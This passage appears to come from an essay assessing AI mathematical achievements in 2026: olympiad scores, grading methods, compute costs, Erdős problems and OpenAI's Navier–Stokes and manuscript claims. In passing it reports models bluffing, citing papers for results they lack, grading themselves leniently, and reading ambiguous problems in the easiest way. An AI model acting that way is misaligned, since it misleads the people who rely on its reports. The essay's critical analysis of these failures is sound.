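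Pre-specification also does not constrain choices made before the test. A company can try several versions of a model and release the best, or leave a disappointing result out of its report. Anthropic says it runs its evaluations on the final version unless it states otherwise. Repeating the whole test a few times with a mediocre model would also have been unlikely to produce 24 accepted proofs.

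The model is unlikely to have relied on memorised solutions. Its knowledge ends in May 2026, before the exam on 15 and 16 July, and without tools it could not search the web. Later tests need more care to rule out memorisation, because Evan Chen had compiled solutions to all six problems by 17 July.

However, Opus 5 is not a clean test of learning from human writing, because Anthropic trained it partly on synthetic data generated by other models and gave it further training after pretraining. Nemotron also learned partly from model-generated text.

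### Informal tests and what they cost

Deedy Das's test is much weaker evidence. It covered Axiom's model and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Claude did the grading, and criticizes much of the press for treating these scores as equivalent to officially graded ones. The score for Anthropic's own Claude model is a particular concern because language models tend to grade their own answers generously.

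Cline's test of eight models shows how much such scores can vary. Two models graded the proofs with the source of each proof hidden, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, but Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35 instead of the 42 that Das reported. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from the runs, the surrounding software or the graders.

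Cline ran every model several times, partly because of faults in its own software, and kept the best score on each problem instead of specifying in advance which run would count. Its scores are therefore upper estimates of what a model achieves in one attempt. Its prices are lower estimates because they cover only the best runs: $3.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $17.20 for Fable 5 and $5.13 for Kimi K3.

In Das's test, Claude Fable 5 reportedly used about 0.7 million tokens and cost $51, while GPT-5.6 Sol used about 0.23 million tokens and cost $20. Nemotron used 707 million tokens to produce its six submitted proofs, about 1,000 times as many as Fable 5 and 3,000 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are not directly comparable because Nemotron's includes hundreds of discarded attempts and all the judging, while Das's may cover only the runs he reported. Tokens from different models also require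 different amounts of computation, and none of the counts includes training.

Anthropic's limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt allows a firmer comparison. Six attempts could use at most about 1.5 million tokens, less than 1/400 of Nemotron's total. The difference is larger on Problem 3, where Nemotron used 641 million tokens and earned one point. The panel accepted all four of Opus 5's proofs of that problem, each written within a limit about 1/2,500 of the tokens Nemotron used.

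### Search inside a single attempt

A single attempt by a reasoning model can include a lot of searching. Before writing the final proof, which is all the graders see, the model produces a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, test it on small cases, find a flaw and start again.

Suppose one approach in ten works on a problem, and exploring an approach takes 20,000 tokens. In 256,000 tokens, a model can explore twelve approaches and have room left to write up the proof. If it always recognises an approach that works, it succeeds 72 percent of the time. A tester would record this as a pass@1 of 72 percent. A model that stopped after one approach would have a pass@1 of 10 percent, and to match the first model it would need twelve attempts and a selector that always picked out a correct one.

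Searching within one attempt has an advantage over best-of-n because each new approach can use what the model found in the last one, much as in refinement. A weakness is that the model must check its own work. If it doesn't detect that an approach is broken, it writes up a wrong proof.

Pre-specification rules out selection among finished attempts, but a model can still try several ideas within an attempt and keep the best one. So a high pass@1 doesn't show that the model finds the right idea immediately. Anthropic doesn't report how many approaches Opus 5 abandoned or how many tokens each proof took. Cline published its models' traces, so someone could count the abandoned approaches in those.

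The best available evidence comes from testing whether adding an outside search helps. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, ran this test on five models with the 2026 problems. The AutoFyn program runs a model for many rounds. In each round, the model starts afresh from written notes on earlier rounds, and copies of it explore approaches, write proofs and review them. A separate check, which can refute a proof but never confirm one, looks for counterexamples in small cases and errors in the algebra.

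Compared with the coding agent from each model's developer, AutoFyn added 11.3 points for GLM 5.2, 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5. This pattern would be expected if stronger models already do most of the useful searching themselves. Past olympiad medallists reviewed the audits behind these scores.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence for that explanation. Fable 5 had no room to improve, so AutoFyn could not have raised its score even if the search was helpful. The baseline also wasn't a single attempt, because a coding agent can run programs and revise its work. Hasan and colleagues built AutoFyn themselves, but bias would more likely lead them to overstate its benefit than to hide it.

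Outside search still seems to help on harder tasks, even for a model that scores 42 at the olympiad with little outside help. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes another workflow, with separate sessions for solving, reviewing and verifying. With this workflow, GPT-5.6 scored 251 on Lean-Eval, a set of 304 formal problems, compared with its official score of 112. The official score came from a different setup, so the workflow may not account for the whole increase.

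Opus 5 must have done better than Nemotron because it had better ideas or dropped bad ones sooner, not because its chain of thought was longer. If Nemotron's hundreds of attempts at Problem 3 were about as long as those on Nvidia's development problems, it had nearly as much room to search within each attempt as Opus 5 did, and it made far more attempts.

Those skills came from training, probably in part from reinforcement learning. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts Opus 5 made during training, so the total computation that went into finding those proofs is unknown.

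### The 2026 USAMO

Another new contest had shown rapid progress four months before the IMO. MathArena ran several models on the 2026 USAMO, which has six proof problems and takes nine hours, like the IMO. The scores, from Enterprise DNA (2026), convert to points as follows.

| Model | Score | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 19.7 |
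| Step-3.5-Flash | 44.6% | 18.7 |

MathArena guarded against contamination mainly by running the test shortly after the contest ended on 22 March. Three models marked each proof, and the lowest mark counted, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026). MathArena's team then reviewed every solution by hand, as it explains in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). This review makes the scores more trustworthy than Das's or Cline's, which rest on models' judgments alone.

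Enterprise DNA contrasts these scores with the previous year's, when the leading models scored close to zero. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) describes that earlier test, in which each model attempted every problem four times and four people with national-team-level experience marked the anonymised proofs. The improvement was less sudden than this contrast suggests. Later in 2025, Google's gold-medal model scored 69 percent on the same problems, although they were public by then.

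The table also includes two models on Anthropic's panel, which judged Opus 5's proofs in July. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 47 percent on a slightly easier kind of contest. A judge with a marking scheme doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, but Opus 4.6 was probably marking some proofs it could not have written. That is a good reason to give more weight to the six proofs that human experts checked.

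### A test with no room at the top

The 2026 olympiad was hard for human contestants. Seven of the 666, about 1 percent, had perfect scores, according to The Straits Times. The median score was zero on both Problem 3 and Problem 6, by Cline's count. Easy problems therefore can't explain the models' perfect scores, though they could partly explain the models' 35 points in 2025.

Das wrote that AI "has officially moved well past IMO math", but a perfect score doesn't measure how far past, because a model that barely solves the hardest problem gets the same 42 points as one that could solve far harder problems.

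Even differences in reliability are hard to see. A model that solves each problem 99 percent of the time gets a perfect score on 94 percent of six-problem papers, and one that solves each problem 95 percent of the time does so on 74 percent. The two models will usually get the same score on a single olympiad, although the second fails individual problems five times as often. *Beyond Benchmarks* draws a similar conclusion about small sets of proof problems. MathArena uses these sets to track the field's progress and warns against using them to compare models.

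In 2025, models already mainly needed to become more reliable on much of contest mathematics. In an Epoch AI analysis, GPT-5 averaged 78 percent on 15 harder problems from a Harvard and MIT tournament, rated 5.5 to 6 on the Art of Problem Solving difficulty scale, but solved 14 of them at least once. The models MathArena tested had also solved each of five problems rated 7 at least once, though not every time. By 2026, Opus 5 could solve six olympiad problems in all four attempts, as far as its judges could tell.

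The olympiad can still separate weaker models, as Cline's scores for each problem show.

| Solver | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
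| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

(The median total is not the sum of the medians for each problem.)

A good workflow can remove even these differences. With the workflow from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 solved formal versions of all six problems, graded without partial credit. Kimi K3 had scored 35 in Cline's test. Both models also got full marks on the 2026 international olympiads in physics and informatics, and about 97 percent in chemistry. The paper appeared in October, long after solutions to the mathematics problems were public, so its olympiad scores are weaker evidence than Opus 5's.

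The leading models' scores differ more on tests based on research mathematics. ArxivMath, another MathArena project, turns results from the abstracts of new papers into questions with a checkable answer. Anthropic reports that on the 49 questions from June 2026, after Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, Opus 5 averaged 90.8 percent without tools, compared with 86.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With tools, its score rose only to 91.3 percent. These questions are closer to the work of professional mathematicians, but they require only a final answer, which had already appeared in a paper.

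## Problems no human had solved

Unlike an olympiad problem, an open problem has no known solution, so a correct proof would be one that no author in the training data had published. In 2026, AI systems produced such proofs, including some for questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The strength of these proofs as evidence that models can exceed the people who wrote their training data depends on how hard people had tried to solve the problems and how many failed attempts accompanied each success.

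### When "open" means that nobody has looked

Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains an online list of them. At the end of October 2025, the list marked 685 of 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). A problem marked open may already have been solved without anyone reporting the solution to the list.

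That month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions to ten problems that the list had not yet marked as solved. This was still useful, since mathematicians had been wasting time on problems that others had already solved.

Even a careful search can miss an old solution. Erdős Problem 397, posed in 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam used to choose China's IMO team. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. A model trained on such a source might reproduce the argument without anyone recognising it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

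### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, adds a verifier and a reviser to Deep Think. It keeps writing, checking and repairing a solution until the verifier approves it or the system reaches a preset limit.

The verifier judges the finished answer separately from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that this helps a model detect flaws it missed while writing. They suggest this may be because a long chain of thought can make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is, or because training encourages models to bluff. Web search greatly reduced how often Aletheia invented papers, though it still sometimes cites real papers for results they don't contain.

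In December 2025, Google ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's list then marked as open.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked as open | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a solution | 212 |
| Experts could judge the solution right or wrong | 200 |
| The solution was technically correct | 63 |
| It also answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Nobody had found an earlier solution | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended, and that reading often made the problem trivial. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. A proof assistant would not fix this, because it would confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement.

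Aletheia found five of the 13 good answers in the literature. It worked out another four itself, but people then found earlier solutions to those problems. The last four seem to be new, though two of them answer only part of a problem. Google first counted six new solutions, then five, and finally four as more old solutions turned up.

Human experts did most of the selection. Aletheia's verifier cut the pool from 700 to 212, a factor of about three, and the experts then cut it by a factor of 53. A solution picked at random from the 212 would have had about a one in sixteen chance of correctly answering the intended question.

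However, this is selection among problems, not among attempts at one problem. Sorting through 700 problems reveals which ones the system can solve but doesn't make any single proof more likely. A better test for luck is whether a similar system can solve the same problems again. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, which used the same underlying model but about twice the computation. It solved eight, including three of the four that seem to be new. Those three solutions were probably not one-in-a-thousand accidents, although Deep Think also explores many ideas in parallel.

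The experts thought none of the four new solutions was worth a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Aletheia's most advanced unaided result was a general formula for eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who had been studying them could calculate only some examples. Aletheia solved the general case with methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field those mathematicians didn't know well. Feng and colleagues consider the result publishable but not a major advance. The success was also unusual, because Aletheia made no progress on most of the other research problems they tried.

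*First Proof*, a test organised by academic mathematicians, gives a more complete record of successes and failures. Its first round had ten lemmas that the organisers had proved but not published. Google ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. One run solved four problems and the other five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six, according to a majority of the experts consulted. This is a pass@2 score, because experts had to pick the better answer. Aletheia returned no solution to the other four problems in either run.

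### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him and describes a benchmark meant to avoid this selective reporting. Epoch AI gives every model the same open problems and budget, and reports every result.

An earlier set from Epoch AI, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, asks for objects that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Few research questions have this form, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the set's problems have no solution of the required kind. The Erdős set instead asks for proofs that Lean can check. A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair test.

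Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can write programs, delegate work to copies of itself, and consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

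GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. The table includes both these and the original attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
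| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much, and solved five. The average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000, and the three extra solutions cost around $67,000 each.

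Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time for less than $300, so extended search made no difference to them. It did matter for the next three, where Lean could identify the successful attempts without error. Astra solved none of the remaining 56, though an average success rate above 1.7 percent would have given it a 95 percent chance of solving at least one. A few more attempts of the same kind would probably achieve nothing on most of the list.

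The extra attempts changed both the budget and the number of tries, so they can't show which helped more. The first run suggests that a larger budget alone can help. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and accidentally let it spend about $550 per problem. Astra also solved Problem 1 in that run, for $405, but Epoch AI didn't count that solution. With a budget less than twice as large, a single attempt at each problem would therefore have produced three solutions instead of two.

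These single attempts are also much longer than an olympiad attempt, with the successful ones taking between 5 and 84 hours. But the scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it could find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, which is more likely when the argument needs standard theorems that Mathlib lacks.

### What the five proofs contain

Bloom has written an informal explanation of each of Astra's five solutions. He calls the proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, "surprisingly short and elegant".

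The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k vertices, for any k up to n. An easy argument proves this for graphs with more than twice that many edges, but mathematicians had proved the conjecture itself only in special cases.

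Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the vertices in every possible order, and each time count the neighbours of the first vertex. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!, where m is the number of edges.
2. For any tree T on k vertices, an induction shows that this total is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!. Here C(T) is a count that is zero if the graph contains no copy of T.
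3. If there is no copy of T, then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain T.

The second step contains the real idea. Nothing in the outline requires advanced theory, yet specialists had missed it for more than sixty years.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(n−1) have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number eventually falls below any such fraction as n grows. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found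 more natural.

Problem 126 asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted any improvement on that rate. Astra solved the problem in all four attempts, using three different arguments that gave lower bounds growing like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Repeated attempts therefore produced a stronger theorem even though each one succeeded.

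Astra also disproved Problem 74, which Erdős and two colleagues had expected to be true. Bloom says its proof of Problem 571 is the hardest of the five, and that it will take time to work out how that proof relates to the large body of existing work on the problem. Lean has confirmed all five proofs, but it can't measure how much of an argument is new.

### OpenAI's larger claims

OpenAI's first widely accepted success came in May 2026, when an internal model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model's counterexample as a construction from algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied this branch of mathematics to the problem before, and that related techniques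 solved other important problems within days. Bloom, who considers many earlier AI solutions minor, calls this one and the solutions to Problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment".

In August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE points out that none had been peer reviewed. Noam Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company didn't disclose how many.

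One of the ten results, in group theory, was a proof that nonsofic groups exist. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, older models already had the necessary ability, and part of Astra's achievement was to show which problem was within reach. But the later attempts had an advantage, because the people running them knew that a proof existed and what it had to prove.

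The most famous claim followed on 8 September and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that it can break down, with a written version and one in Lean. In the proposed example, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy remains finite.

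Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D in Clay's formulation of the problem, which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The proof would count as an answer, but it would not show that solutions can break down without an external force.

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens, about 56 times as many as Nemotron used in its whole olympiad run. The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they could build on each other's partial results. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean.

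Part of the controversy is about credit. OpenAI says that its effort followed rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern the forced Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they obtained it first. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that other rumours concerned the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. Tao, quoted by Willison, warned that a mere rumour can now set off a massive AI effort, and he fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

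Quanta Magazine's headline treated the problem as solved, but International Business Times Australia reported in September that no one had independently verified the proof and that Clay had not accepted it. The Lean version makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely if the formal statement is right, which specialists in fluid equations would have to confirm.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the company published results for about 9 percent of the problems. This figure isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI released only the results it considered significant enough.

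International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. It also lists a claimed result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8.

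About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs in October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest depended on written arguments that experts must check by hand. On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments or clarify their conditions.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times Australia reports that the group advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible, given the number of manuscripts and how quickly people found errors.

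Bloom's list is a better check on at least some of the results. He chose his 68 conjectures in August, so OpenAI could not have influenced which ones counted as important. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Only five came from Epoch AI's own attempts with Astra.

The amount of search behind the manuscripts is in dispute. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. The exceptions include the zeta function result. If this is right, OpenAI mostly chose among problems and did little choosing among attempts, unlike in the Navier–Stokes work.

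Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says that until others can run the model and replicate the results, people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified." The company has not published the prompts, even though its advisory group had asked AI developers to disclose them. Sutherland's objection is about how the model found the proofs, so it would apply even to proofs that Lean has confirmed.

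### New ideas or known techniques

Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that these models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done." The unit-distance and eigenweights results illustrate how a model can go beyond an individual expert. In both, the model brought in methods from a field that people working on the problem had not used successfully. This resembles the generalization that Abreu and colleagues tested with simple facts.

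Aletheia's developers wrote in early 2026 that its successes seemed to come from "clever technical manipulations or vast knowledge retrieval" rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity. They also acknowledged that creativity is subjective.

Adamczewski and Bloom think the difference is hard to judge even for the much harder problems in their set. Solutions to open problems, including those found by humans, often combine existing ideas in new ways, and a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. A proof that recombines known techniques can still exceed what any earlier author had managed, and that is enough to make it a counterexample to the author ceiling.

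Wide knowledge explains some of Astra's proofs better than others. The Erdős–Sós proof uses counting and induction, which every specialist knows. A long search is a more natural explanation, since Astra spent 20 hours on the successful attempt and failed in two others. But three attempts are very few for a problem on which many experts had failed, so Astra must have been good at choosing which ideas to pursue.

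All of these systems worked on questions that people had asked. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, writes that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A model has to find some intermediate statements itself to write a long proof, but neither Bloom's list nor OpenAI's 4,000 problems tests whether it can come up with worthwhile questions.
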